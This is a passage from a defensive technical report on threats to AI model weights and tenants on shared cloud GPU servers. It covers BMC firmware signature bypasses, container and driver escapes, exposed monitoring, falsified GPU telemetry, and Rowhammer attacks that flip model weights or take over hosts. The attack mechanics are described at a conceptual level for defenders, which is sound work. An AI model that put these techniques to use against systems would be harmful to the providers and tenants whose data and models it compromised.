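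AMI issued a fix in March 2025, but each server maker had to build it into its own firmware, and operators then had to install that firmware. Makers that use the affected products include NVIDIA, AMD and Supermicro, according to *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets*. Nobody has publicly identified the attackers. Eclypsium suspected espionage groups working for the Chinese government, but this remains a guess because no details of the attacks are public.

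Moore's research suggests that many more servers are open to attack. He and his company runZero compared about 125,000 management devices on the public internet with about 130,000 on companies' internal networks. Most of the devices in both groups were BMCs.

| Devices that an attacker could exploit without a credential | Public internet | Internal networks |
|---|---|---|
| Through flaws already known | 2.0% | 8.3% |
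| Including Moore's new findings | 22.9% | 29.2% |

The figures for internal networks are worse, although companies often treat a private network as enough protection. Neither sample measures how common the flaws are in AI clouds. runZero is withholding the technical details until manufacturers have had time to respond. It advises operators to keep management interfaces off the internet and on a dedicated network or VPN. CNN reported that the flaws Moore found offer a way into the hardware that Eclypsium used in its demonstration.

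Cybernews' *Nvidia hit by hackers* reports that the ransomware gang INC Ransom claimed to have stolen 650 gigabytes of NVIDIA data, including BMC firmware and debugging material. NVIDIA has not confirmed the breach. If the claim is true, more flaws may be found.

### How altered firmware passed Supermicro's signature check

An intruder who wants to keep access to a BMC can try to install altered firmware. The BMC should reject it because it lacks a valid signature from the manufacturer. On many Supermicro boards, this signature check failed repeatedly, even though nobody had stolen the signing key or broken the cryptography.

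A table in a Supermicro firmware image lists where the image's signed parts are. The BMC reads the table, hashes the listed parts and compares the result with the signature. Because of a flaw, the BMC could accept a table that an attacker had altered to point to intact copies of the genuine parts. The signature then matched, but the BMC started different code from elsewhere in the image.

Supermicro issued its first fix in January 2025. That September, *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) reported that researchers at the security firm Binarly had bypassed the fix and found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. Supermicro's next fixes added conditions that the table had to meet, but Binarly built tables that met them. The resulting vulnerabilities are CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007, which affect boards with two different table formats.

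Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* lists more than 100 affected board models and rates both flaws 7.2 out of 10 for severity. The company knew of no malicious use. According to Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, an attacker must have administrator access to the BMC or trick an administrator into installing the image. The flaws are therefore most dangerous when combined with a login bypass, because they turn a temporary intrusion into a lasting one. A successful attacker gains full control of the BMC and access to the host's operating system.

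Ivanov (2026) reports in *Have you patched?* that Binarly's altered code ran on one of the tested boards whether or not the board's root-of-trust feature was on, although that feature should have helped protect the board.

Supermicro released further fixes in January 2026 that restrict where the parts of a firmware image can be placed. Ivanov concluded that they block this kind of manipulation and stop an attacker from reinstalling older, vulnerable firmware. He was still concerned that Supermicro used the same signing key on the boards he examined, so the old images still have valid signatures and only the new placement rules keep them out. He was also concerned that on one board the new check runs in the BMC's ordinary operating system instead of a protected environment, so an attacker who already controls that system could bypass it.

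### What reinstallation leaves behind

The BMC's firmware is on a separate flash chip that the host's operating system does not normally write to, so the usual ways of cleaning a server differ greatly in how they affect that firmware.

| Action | Altered weights in memory | Altered operating system on disk | Altered BMC firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reload the model from a verified file | Removed | Remains | Remains |
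| Reinstall the host's operating system | Removed | Removed | Remains |
| Replace the disks | Removed | Removed | Remains |
| Update the BMC through its own software | Remains | Remains | May remain |
| Rewrite the BMC's flash chip from outside | Remains | Remains | Removed |

An ordinary BMC update is unreliable because it relies on the suspect software to replace itself. Moore cites iLOBleed, malware that researchers found in HPE BMCs in 2021, which simulated its own firmware upgrade and stayed in place. Moore also found a way to keep control of some BMCs without changing their firmware. An unsigned configuration backup places a file where the BMC will run it at start-up, and a reset did not remove the file.

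This matters most when a provider rents out whole servers, because the next customer receives whatever the previous one left in the hardware. In a 2019 experiment it called Cloudborne, Eclypsium rented a server from IBM's SoftLayer cloud, changed one harmless bit of the BMC firmware, added a BMC user account, and returned the server. IBM's cleaning process removed the account but not the altered bit. IBM rated the problem as low severity and said it would rewrite the firmware on every BMC between customers. Eclypsium considered that rating too low because an attacker could have used the same weakness to steal data or disable the server.

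Binarly argues that the Supermicro flaws create the same danger in AI clouds, because malicious firmware can remain on a server after it is prepared for its next customer and might give an attacker access to that customer's models and data. Binarly's announcement does not report any case of this happening.

### Checks by tenants and by providers

Bolted, a research design that Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues presented at the USENIX Annual Technical Conference in 2019, lets tenants check a server's firmware themselves before they use it:

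1. The provider takes a free server and connects it to an isolated network called an airlock, where it can reach only the services that will check and prepare it.
2. The server starts with LinuxBoot, an open-source replacement for much of the usual start-up firmware, while a TPM records the measurements. Because the source is public, the tenant can build the firmware and work out the expected hash.
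3. An attestation service compares the measurements with reference values. The tenant can run this service and choose the values.
4. If the measurements match, the server joins the tenant's private network. If they do not, the provider keeps it out of use.

A tenant who runs the attestation service can check that the start-up firmware is clean without taking the provider's word for it, but still relies on the provider to keep the networks separate and other customers away from the BMC. The check covers only what the TPM measures, so a server with a Cloudborne-style alteration could pass if nothing measures the BMC or the DPU.

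The largest providers handle firmware protection themselves. Oracle reinstalls firmware between tenants, AWS blocks the main processors from writing to it, and Microsoft's Hydra design authenticates and measures the firmware of the baseboard management controller (BMC). Bare-metal providers also disable an internal channel between the host and the BMC, according to Moore. On many servers, a tenant with full control of the host could otherwise use this channel to create a BMC administrator account without knowing any BMC password.

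Some GPU clouds test their suppliers' firmware as well. In 2026 Supermicro credited the red team (staff who attack their company's systems to find weaknesses) at the GPU cloud CoreWeave with finding another BMC flaw. According to Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure*, an attacker with administrator privileges could make the BMC run unintended commands. Other providers buy such checks. For example, DigitalOcean is a customer of Eclypsium, which advertises a case study with it in *BTS #80*, an August 2026 podcast episode.

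A tenant can ask a provider whether the IOMMU restricts the DPU, who can reach the management network, and whether anything other than the BMC verifies or rewrites the BMC's firmware. A tenant who rents a virtual machine has almost no way to check the answers.

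## Nvidia's drivers, container toolkit and monitoring tools on shared servers

A flaw in the software that connects tenants to a server's GPUs can let an attacker take over the server without going through its BMC or DPU. NVIDIA writes most of that software, and much of it runs with full control of the machine.

### How a program gets a GPU

A program that needs a GPU calls NVIDIA's libraries, which pass its requests to the kernel driver that controls the GPU. The driver runs inside the operating system's kernel, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in the driver may gain control of the whole system. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24190*, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, describes one such flaw in the driver's kernel layer.

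Containers on the same machine all use that machine's kernel. Linux keeps them apart by restricting the files, processes and devices that each one can see. A new container has no GPU, so NVIDIA's Container Toolkit adds one:

1. The tenant supplies a container image, which holds the files and settings for the container.
2. The host's container software creates the container and calls the Toolkit.
3. A Toolkit program, running on the host with administrator rights, gives the container access to the GPU and the driver's libraries.
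4. The tenant's program starts in the container and sends its work to the host's kernel driver.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, in which the tenant can install NVIDIA's driver. The hypervisor may give the virtual machine a whole GPU. If several virtual machines share a GPU, the host also needs NVIDIA's Virtual GPU Manager, a virtualisation driver that divides the GPU among them. On some VMware hosts, the manager consists of a driver in the hypervisor and a background management program, according to NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Management Pack for VMware Aria Operations User Guide*.

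| Software | Where it runs | What an attacker could gain by taking it over | Who updates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel driver on a shared container host | Host's kernel | The host and all its containers | Provider |
| Kernel driver in a virtual machine | That machine's kernel | That virtual machine | Tenant |
| Virtual GPU Manager | Hypervisor's host | The host and possibly all its virtual machines | Provider |
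| Container Toolkit | Any machine that starts GPU containers | That machine and all its containers | Provider in a managed service, tenant in its own virtual machine |

### Containers and virtual machines as boundaries

Programs in containers can make hundreds of kinds of request to the host's Linux kernel, and the GPU driver adds more. A serious flaw in the code that handles any of them can give an attacker control of the host and every other tenant's container. Tenants in virtual machines normally reach the host only through the hypervisor and its virtual devices, which involve much less code. If each tenant's containers run in a separate virtual machine, an attacker who breaks out of a container is still inside their own virtual machine and needs another flaw to reach other tenants.

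Hypervisors have such flaws too. In July 2026 Broadcom fixed one in a virtual network adapter for its VMware hypervisor. According to The Hacker News' *Three Critical VMware Flaws Allow Auth Bypass, Code Execution, and VM Escape* (2026), an administrator inside a virtual machine could use it to run code on the host. Tenants usually have administrator rights on their own virtual machines. Broadcom had found no evidence of attacks.

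Root.cz's *Chyba v KVM na procesorech AMD* describes a flaw in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, that affects hosts with AMD processors. A user with few privileges inside a virtual machine could read and change the host's memory, including that of other virtual machines. Linux distributors had not yet released corrected kernels when the article appeared. The interim advice was to restart the host after turning off nested virtualisation, which lets tenants run virtual machines inside their own.

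Sharing a GPU weakens the boundary further, because tenants can then also attack the Virtual GPU Manager. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists a flaw through which a malicious virtual machine could overflow the manager's memory and perhaps run code there. Another entry in GCVE (2025) describes a milder flaw that let a virtual machine read GPU statistics influenced by other tenants' work. A tenant with valuable weights is safer with a virtual machine that has a whole GPU to itself. This costs more, but it also avoids the memory errors that tenants sharing a GPU can cause each other.

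### The Container Toolkit flaw

Wiz, a cloud security company that Google owns, found a flaw in the step where the Toolkit prepares a container on the host. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that the Toolkit's setup program inherited settings from the container image. Whoever wrote the image could use those settings to make the program run their own code with administrator rights on the host. Wiz needed only three lines to define a malicious image.

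The flaw, CVE-2025-23266, has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. It affected Container Toolkit versions up to 1.17.7, though those before 1.17.5 were vulnerable only in one mode. NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.17.8. Operators who could not update immediately could turn off the part of the setup that caused it.

Managed AI services were the most exposed, because many of them run different customers' containers on one host. A malicious customer could have taken over the host and then stolen or altered other customers' data and models. Wiz wrote that the flaw could affect thousands of organisations, but did not explain how it reached that number.

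An organisation that ran containers only in its own virtual machine was at less risk from other tenants, but it could still lose control of that machine by running a malicious image from a public collection. Keeping the machine off the internet would not have helped, because the attack arrived inside the image.

Wiz reported the flaw to NVIDIA on 17 May 2025 through the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin. NVIDIA announced the fix on 15 July, and Wiz published a working example two days later. Any provider that took a week to update its hosts was therefore vulnerable for several days to customers using the published example.

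The year before, Wiz had reported a similar flaw in the Toolkit, CVE-2024-0132. Wiz had also used container escapes to reach customers' data at two cloud services, Replicate and DigitalOcean. It recommends never using containers as the only barrier between tenants and adding at least one stronger barrier, such as virtual machines. Wiz sells cloud security products, but its repeated container escapes are good evidence for this advice.

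### The driver bulletins of 2026

NVIDIA announces driver fixes in batches. The January 2026 batch covered three flaws, all of high severity, according to heise's *Nvidia Security Vulnerabilities*. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* of 19 May 2026 covered 13 flaws, eight of them of high severity, according to heise's *Nvidia graphics card drivers on Linux and Windows vulnerable*. At that time, NVIDIA had not indicated that attackers were exploiting them.

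The most serious flaw in the May bulletin was CVE-2026-24187, with a score of 8.8. It is a use-after-free error, meaning the driver keeps using a block of memory after releasing it. An attacker who fills that block with their own data in the meantime might be able to run code or steal information. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-24187* (2026), the attacker needs only an ordinary account on the machine and no help from another user. A tenant with a GPU container on a shared host may already have enough access.

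The same flaw affected the ordinary driver, the driver inside virtual machines and the Virtual GPU Manager. Tenants could update the driver in their own virtual machine but had to rely on the provider to update the host.

The Virtual GPU Manager had further flaws. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24200* describes another use-after-free error that might let an attacker run code. CVE-2026-24201 could let an attacker read or alter data outside the proper area of memory. Tenable's *NVIDIA Virtual GPU Manager Multiple Vulnerabilities (May 2026)* (2026) also lists a flaw in Multi-Instance GPU, a feature that splits one GPU into partitions. Changing the partitions could corrupt data or make the GPU hang. NVIDIA fixed the manager's flaws in releases 16.14, 19.5 and 20.1 of its virtual GPU software.

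These releases are already out of date. On 30 September NVIDIA announced fixes for another 114 flaws. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports that 98 were in the GPU driver, 63 of them rated high severity. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) reports that the other 16 were in the virtual GPU software. One of those 16, CVE-2026-47574, is in the Virtual GPU Manager for Linux and has a severity score of 9.9 out of 10.

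The increase from three driver flaws to 98 means that a host updated in June was missing many fixes by October. It does not show that NVIDIA's code became worse, because the count also rises when people search harder.

### Monitoring tools open to the internet

NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter reads data such as temperature, memory use and errors from a server's GPUs and makes it available to monitoring systems over the network. In four scans between March and May 2026, the security firm Lava found more than 2,000 servers whose exporters anyone on the internet could read. These servers had over 12,000 GPUs, worth an estimated $100 million. The exporters belonged to nearly 300 organisations, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*.

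None of the servers required a login, so an outsider could see which GPUs an organisation had and how heavily it used them. Lava also examined Node Exporter, a separate open-source tool that reports on the rest of a server. The researchers identified one server's Dell model, operating system and firmware versions from its public data. An attacker could look up known flaws in those versions.

Putting DCGM Exporters on public addresses was a configuration error. The GPU cloud Voltage Park confirmed that its customers had set up all 71 of the exposed exporters on its servers, and its security team contacted them. Those 71 are less than 4% of the total, too few to establish who was responsible at other providers. Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* quotes Lava's technology chief as saying that customers often don't know what they are "inheriting or exposing".

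Lava also found a flaw in the exporter itself. About a quarter of the exposed servers offered profiling pages, which developers use to study a program's performance. An attacker could send many requests to these pages at once, using up the exporter's memory and crashing it. The extra load could also slow down AI work on the same server. Lava's researchers found the same behaviour in an unmodified copy of NVIDIA's official container, after first assuming that operators had turned the pages on by mistake.

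NVIDIA announced the flaw, CVE-2026-47483, on 28 July 2026 and gave it a severity score of 8.2. *CVE-2026-47483* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists denial of service and information disclosure as possible effects, but not code execution. Version 4.8.2 fixes the flaw, and the profiling pages are now off by default.

Operators needed to both update the exporter and put it behind a firewall, because an updated exporter can still expose its readings to the internet, and a firewall does not protect an old exporter from attacks inside the network. AMD's monitoring program for its own GPUs had a comparable weakness. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0481* (2026), it did not restrict the network addresses on which it accepted connections, which might have let a remote attacker change the GPUs' configuration.

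### A library that hid cryptocurrency mining

Even a private, fully updated monitoring tool can give false readings if an attacker controls the server. In October 2026 the security company Elastic described a case it calls REF3364, in which a replaced NVIDIA library reported GPUs as idle while they were mining cryptocurrency.

A reading normally passes through several pieces of software before an operator sees it:

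1. The kernel driver obtains the reading from the GPU.
2. An NVIDIA library requests the reading from the driver.
3. A monitoring tool calls the library and receives a number.
4. The tool displays the number or sends it to a dashboard.

Someone who replaces the library can make the dashboard show a false number even if the GPU, the driver and the monitoring tool are all genuine. Installing another monitoring tool may not help, because it may use the same library.

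An operator could catch a careless attacker by hashing the library and comparing the result with the hash of NVIDIA's version. But an attacker with administrator rights could also replace the hashing program, or alter the kernel so that it shows a clean copy of the library to anyone who checks. Measured boot would miss a library replaced after start-up, just as it would miss weights changed in memory.

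Useful evidence must come from something the attacker does not control. Suppose each of eight GPUs uses 100 watts when idle and 900 when mining. If all eight are mining while the dashboard shows them as idle, a power meter outside the server would show 6,400 watts more than expected. Records from a network switch might also show connections to a mining service. The provider can make both checks, but a tenant usually can't. A tenant could notice its own jobs slowing down, but would probably miss mining that stopped whenever a job started.

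Security scanners can have the same weakness. Tenable's check for the May flaws relies on the version number that the Virtual GPU Manager reports, without testing the software itself. This is enough to find servers that an honest operator forgot to update, but it is poor evidence about a server that an attacker may already control. A GPU's signed measurements of its own firmware are harder to forge, because the signing key is in the GPU and not on the host.

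### The breach of NVIDIA's Brev platform

Brev is an NVIDIA service that helps developers set up and use GPU machines in the cloud. It creates keys that let developers connect to these machines over SSH, a common way to log in to a remote computer. Anyone who copies a key may be able to log in to the customer's virtual machine.

NVIDIA found unauthorised activity on Brev between 4 and 20 October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys*, the company told affected customers that the intruders might have obtained their SSH keys. NVIDIA had already replaced the keys and updated the customers' machines. It said it had found no evidence of misuse, but it did not say how the intruders got in or whether they had reached customers' data.

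This was a failure of the provider's management service, and the public account gives no evidence of a flaw in a GPU, driver or hypervisor. A customer who had installed every driver update could still have lost control of a virtual machine. Confidential computing might not have helped either, because encrypting memory does not stop someone from logging in with a valid key.

Replacing a key stops anyone from using the old one, but an intruder who had already logged in could have added another key or copied passwords stored on the machine. Tom's Hardware quotes a threat analyst who advises customers in such incidents to remove unauthorised SSH keys and replace their other credentials. Customers can also check their login records from the 16 days, though an intruder with administrator rights could have edited them.

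Wiz counted at least nine other AI development platforms with similar security incidents in October, and found that attackers were looking for stored settings that gave access to AI services. In two cases involving stolen credentials for Amazon's Bedrock service, attackers made about 2.5 million calls to AI models, which would have cost about $100,000 at list prices.

### What a signature leaves open, and what to ask

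Like Supermicro's old firmware images, an old driver or container still has a valid signature after NVIDIA releases a fix for a flaw in it, so a signature check does not show that the software is up to date.

Attackers can also use genuine software. *Cryptojacking on the fly* (2022) describes how a group called TeamTNT broke into clusters of cloud servers and installed NVIDIA's drivers to mine cryptocurrency. The group did not exploit any flaw in the drivers, and checking the drivers' signatures would not have revealed who controlled the servers.

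A tenant can learn more by putting specific questions to the provider:

- Do other tenants' containers use the same kernel? If so, the host needs version 1.17.8 or later of the Container Toolkit and a current GPU driver.
- Do other tenants use the same GPU? If so, which release of the virtual GPU software does the host run, and does it include the September fixes?
- How many days after the last bulletin did the provider finish updating its hosts?
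- How does the provider find out which version a host is running?
- Which management services hold keys to the tenant's machines?

The number of days matters because updates can interrupt work. OSG's *HIGH NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2026), a notice to organisations that share computing for research, warned that the May updates might require restarting GPU jobs or whole systems. A provider with month-long training jobs therefore has a reason to wait. The notice recommended updating shared machines and those that run outsiders' code first.

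Tenants also have to keep up with updates. AWS's *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2026-312* (2026), an advisory for users of Amazon's version of Linux, covers one of the driver flaws from the May bulletin. AWS released the advisory on 24 July, 66 days after NVIDIA announced the flaw.

NVIDIA maintains several series of drivers at once, so version numbers are easy to misread. Version 580.159.03 contains the fix for CVE-2026-24187, but the higher-numbered 595.58.03 does not. NVIDIA's bulletin is a safer reference than TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*, which told Linux users to look for version 590.48.01 or newer, although the fixed release in the newest series was 595.71.05.

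A tenant in a container can usually read the version of the host's GPU driver, since the container uses that driver. A tenant in a virtual machine can see the version of its own driver but generally has to rely on the provider to report the version of the Virtual GPU Manager.

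## Memory errors that one GPU tenant can cause for another

Tenants who share a GPU can sometimes corrupt each other's data even if the driver has no flaws. An attacker reads certain locations in the GPU's memory so often that nearby bits change. Researchers have known of this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade, and since 2025 several teams have produced it on NVIDIA GPUs.

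### How reading memory can change it

Memory chips store each bit as electrical charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. To read any part of a row, the chip has to activate the whole row, which drains a little charge from cells in neighbouring rows. Charge also leaks away by itself, so the GPU refreshes every row many times a second, normally before any cell loses enough charge to change its bit. But if a program activates one row often enough between refreshes, a bit in a nearby row can flip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The program can cause this even if it doesn't have permission to read or write the row that changes.

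*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) measured how often a memory row must be activated to flip bits in a nearby row on NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation card that some cloud companies also rent out. The card refreshes each row about every 23 milliseconds, and the weakest bits the researchers found flipped after about 12,300 activations within that time. The memory's defence tracks the most active rows and refreshes their neighbours early, but it can track only 16 rows in each bank (a section of a memory chip). The researchers got past it by also activating many decoy rows.

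### How error-correcting memory repairs a flip

Memory with an error-correcting code (ECC) stores check bits beside the data. In a simplified version, four data bits form a square, and each row and column has a check bit that records whether it contains an odd or even number of 1s.

- If one data bit flips, one row check and one column check fail. The bit where that row and column cross must be wrong, so the memory controller flips it back.
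- If two data bits flip, the failed checks no longer point to a single bit. The controller can detect the error but cannot repair it.
- If three data bits flip, one row check and one column check fail, just as if only the fourth bit were wrong. The controller "repairs" the fourth bit. All four bits are now wrong, and every check passes.

Real error-correcting codes are more efficient, but the kind on these GPUs has the same limits. It repairs one flipped bit in a group, detects two without repairing them, and can introduce another error when three bits flip.

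### GPUHammer and a single flipped weight

Lin and colleagues tested four memory banks on each of three cards with ECC off. They found eight bit flips on the A6000 and none on an A100 data-centre GPU or a laptop RTX 3080.

In their attack, two tenants take turns on one GPU, and the attacker has only an ordinary user's rights:

1. The attacker reserves a large part of the memory and hammers it to find a weak bit.
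2. The attacker releases the piece of memory that contains the weak bit. A memory manager that many machine-learning programs use then gives that piece to the victim's model.
3. The attacker hammers a nearby row that they still hold, and a bit flips in one of the model's weights.

The damage depends on which bit flips. A 16-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. For ordinary positive numbers:

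value = 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction / 1024)

A weight of 0.5 has the exponent bits 01110, which is 14, and a fraction of 0, so its value is 2^(−1). Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, which is 30, and changes the value to 2^15, or 32,768, which is 65,536 times too large. Flipping the lowest fraction bit instead would change the weight only to about 0.5005.

The toy model that chose between hospital and home had weights of 1.0 and 0.5. With inputs of 1 and 2, changing the second weight to 32,768 raises the score from 2 to 65,537, so the first input has almost no influence on the answer. A real network adds up many of these products in each layer and passes the sums to the next layer. One enormous sum can therefore dominate most of the calculations that follow. It can also exceed 65,504, the largest number the 16-bit format can hold, and become infinity.

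Lin and colleagues attacked five image-recognition models. One bit flip cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80% to 0.08%, about what random guessing among 1,000 labels would achieve. They reported the worst result from 50 attempts on each model, but eight attempts were enough on average to reduce a model's accuracy by more than 99%. Of the four flips they tried, the two that fell on fraction bits did almost no harm. None fell on the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, so models in that format escaped serious damage.

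NVIDIA advised customers to turn on ECC, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. ECC would have stopped the demonstrated Rowhammer attack, because each of the eight bit flips was alone in its row.

### From GPU memory to the whole server

*GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, notes that the 2025 work found only eight bit flips on a single card. Their attack and another called GeForge became public in April 2026. According to the two teams' *GPU Memory Exploits*, the GDDRHammer researchers studied 25 GPUs with GDDR6, the type of memory in the A6000, and produced about 64 times as many flips on average as earlier work. GeForge caused 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060 and 202 on an RTX 6000, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

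Both attacks target the GPU's page tables, which record where each program's data is in physical memory. The GPU keeps these tables in its own memory, where Rowhammer can corrupt them. The attacker flips a bit in one of their own table entries so that the entry points to another page table. They can then edit that table to give themselves access to any part of the GPU's memory, including other tenants' data. An entry can also point to the host server's memory, so an ordinary user can take over the host if its IOMMU is off.

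A third attack from the same month, *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), works with the IOMMU on. The researchers used an A6000 with ECC off and first gained control of the GPU's memory through its page tables. They then corrupted data that the GPU is allowed to write and that NVIDIA's driver on the host trusts, which made the driver overwrite parts of the operating system's memory. The IOMMU did not block the attack because the GPU wrote only where it had permission.

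They also used their control of the GPU's memory to attack other users of the card in subtler ways. They copied a language model's weights and stole secret keys from an NVIDIA cryptography library. They changed a single branch in the code of NVIDIA's cuBLAS mathematics library, which cut models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. A tenant who checked the weights in the GPU's memory would have found nothing wrong, because only the library had changed.

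ECC could still correct the single bit flips that these attacks relied on, but Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

### GPUThor and the failure of error correction

In August 2026, Lin, Qu and colleagues at the University of Toronto showed in *GPUThor* that ECC was not enough. They tested the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, activating the rows beside the target about 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer had. With ECC off, the four cards produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte, extrapolated from four banks on each card. An attacker could then take over the host in about a minute, while the GPUHammer method needed almost 22 hours on the A6000.

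The table gives the flip rates that each team reported for the A6000 with ECC off.

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte | Control of the host |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Not shown |
| GeForge | 18 | With the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Even with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | With the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Even with ECC and the IOMMU on |

There were so many flips that some fell close together. NVIDIA does not publish its error-correcting code, but the researchers inferred that it protects data in groups of 16 bytes. Across the four cards, they found 387 groups with two flips and two groups with three. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the groups with two flips and both groups with three.

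They then turned on ECC on the A6000 and hammered four banks again. This produced 94 double flips that the card detected but could not repair, and one triple flip that it repaired incorrectly without reporting a problem.

Each double flip stopped every program on the GPU until someone reset the card. An attacker could cause about one such crash per hour, and if each recovery took 18 minutes, the server would be unavailable for about 5.5 hours a day. The damage can also outlast the attacker's rental, because the card permanently retires a row after a double flip and has only eight spare rows in each bank. The A6000 ran out of spares in one bank after 18 hours, which made it eligible for replacement under NVIDIA's warranty.

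Both kinds of error also gave the researchers control of the host. The triple flip silently corrupted a page table, after which they could continue as in GPUBreach, even with the IOMMU on. After a double flip, programs on the GPU keep running for about 10 milliseconds. That was long enough for a prepared attack to gain administrator rights on the host, but only with the IOMMU off. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the attack took less than two minutes.

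The attack that defeats both ECC and the IOMMU therefore depends on one triple flip on one card. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported that the attack gives full control on all four cards with ECC on, but Lin and colleagues tested this only on the A6000, which they had on site. They rented the other three from a cloud provider that did not let them turn ECC on. The A5000 would probably be easier to attack, because it had many more multiple flips.

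NVIDIA published new guidance in August. OSG (2026) summarised it for research-computing sites, recommending that they use ECC together with the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review which users share GPUs. A driver update alone does not fix the problem.

### Data-centre GPUs without known flips

None of these teams showed a successful attack on NVIDIA's A100 or H100, which both use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The GDDRHammer and GeForge teams say that HBM chips have built-in error correction that probably hides single flips. The GPUThor researchers also found no flips on the A10, A30, L4 and L40, but they tested only one gigabyte on each. The DGX B200 server's GPUs also use HBM, but none of the published tests covered them.

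These results are reassuring about known attacks but are weak evidence about future ones. Four banks of an A6000 produced eight flips in 2025 and 57,247 in 2026, and the increase came mainly because the researchers had learned to hammer the memory harder. Lin and colleagues think the cards without flips may have a different built-in defence, which a more sophisticated hammering pattern might get past.

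### What provenance can contribute

A genuine, correctly attested GPU can still have weak memory, because a hash does not measure how easily a memory cell loses its charge. Provenance records can help an operator find the affected machines if the records list the memory as well as the card. The A5000 and A4500 use the same GPU chip design, yet the A5000 had five times as many bit flips per gigabyte. When a new attack becomes public, an operator with these records could identify every server with the affected memory part and stop sharing those GPUs first. OSG told its sites to list their GPU models and memory types for this reason. The memory is soldered to the card, so replacing it generally means replacing the whole GPU.

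Tenants seldom know who made the memory in the GPUs they rent. GPUThor identifies Samsung as the maker of the memory in the researchers' own A6000, but not the maker of the memory in the rented cards, because the cloud provider did not grant the permissions needed to find out.

### Error correction, separate memory or a separate GPU

| Defence | Cost | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| ECC | About 6% of the memory; machine-learning jobs run 3–10% slower | Double flips crash the GPU, and triple flips can go unnoticed |
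| Separate memory for each tenant | Needs a GPU that supports it; one tenant cannot use another's spare memory | The attacker's own data and page tables, and possibly the host |
| A whole GPU for each tenant | The tenant pays for the GPU even when it is idle | The host, if its own kernel runs the GPU driver |

ECC uses only about 3 of the 48 gigabytes on an A6000, and it stops every attack that depends on single bit flips. It also counts the errors it corrects, so a sudden rise can alert an operator to hammering. But Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and an attacker can read it too.

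NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature can give tenants separate parts of memory, so that different tenants' rows never share a bank. GPUHammer says this should block attacks between tenants but does not test it. Cloud providers use the feature mainly on server GPUs with HBM, so it does little for tenants on the workstation cards where Rowhammer works best.

If each tenant gets a whole GPU, the card holds no other tenant's data for an attacker to reach. NVIDIA's confidential computing also assigns whole GPUs to one confidential virtual machine. A dedicated GPU is not enough if the tenant's container uses the host's GPU driver, because GPUBreach can take over the host from a GPU that nobody else is using. In a virtual machine, an attacker who corrupts the driver should gain only the machine they already rent, provided that the IOMMU confines the GPU to that virtual machine's memory. Rowhammer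 is therefore another reason to keep valuable weights in a virtual machine with its own GPU and ECC turned on.

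## The TanStack attack: malicious packages with valid build provenance

A tenant with a GPU to itself can still lose data and credentials through the software packages it installs. On 11 May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a project that makes free JavaScript libraries for web applications. A company that serves a language model might use such libraries in the website where customers type queries. The malicious packages had valid build provenance, which correctly named TanStack's source code and release process.

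### What build provenance contains

Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub and use GitHub Actions to run automated jobs called workflows. One workflow might test each proposed change, and another might build the package and publish it to npm, GitHub's public index of JavaScript packages.

GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) shows the provenance of a real package, which includes the address of the source code repository, a hash that identifies the exact version of the source, the name of the workflow file, the event that started the workflow, the run number, and the type of machine that ran it. Provenance must also contain the hash of the finished package, so that nobody can attach the record to a different file.

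A customer can use these details to trace a package to its source code and to detect a package that somebody built elsewhere and uploaded under the project's name.

### Signing without a stored key

Projects traditionally needed a long-lived token, similar to a password, to publish a package and a private key to sign it. A thief who copied either could use it until the project noticed. Trusted publishing removes the need for the long-lived token. The maintainers tell npm which workflow in which repository may publish their package. When that workflow runs, GitHub can give it an identity token, a short-lived signed statement identifying the workflow, which npm accepts instead of the long-lived token. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, also supports trusted publishing.

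Sigstore, an open-source signing service, uses the same kind of token to replace the stored signing key. Sigstore's *Overview* describes the process:

1. The workflow creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key to Sigstore's certificate authority, together with its identity token.
2. The authority checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to the workflow. The certificate is valid for 10 minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*.
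3. The workflow signs with the private key and then discards it.
4. Sigstore adds the signature, the certificate and the hash of the signed file to a transparency log.

A customer's software can then check the signature, the identity in the certificate, the certificate chain and the log entry. The log shows that the certificate was valid at the time of signing, although it has since expired.

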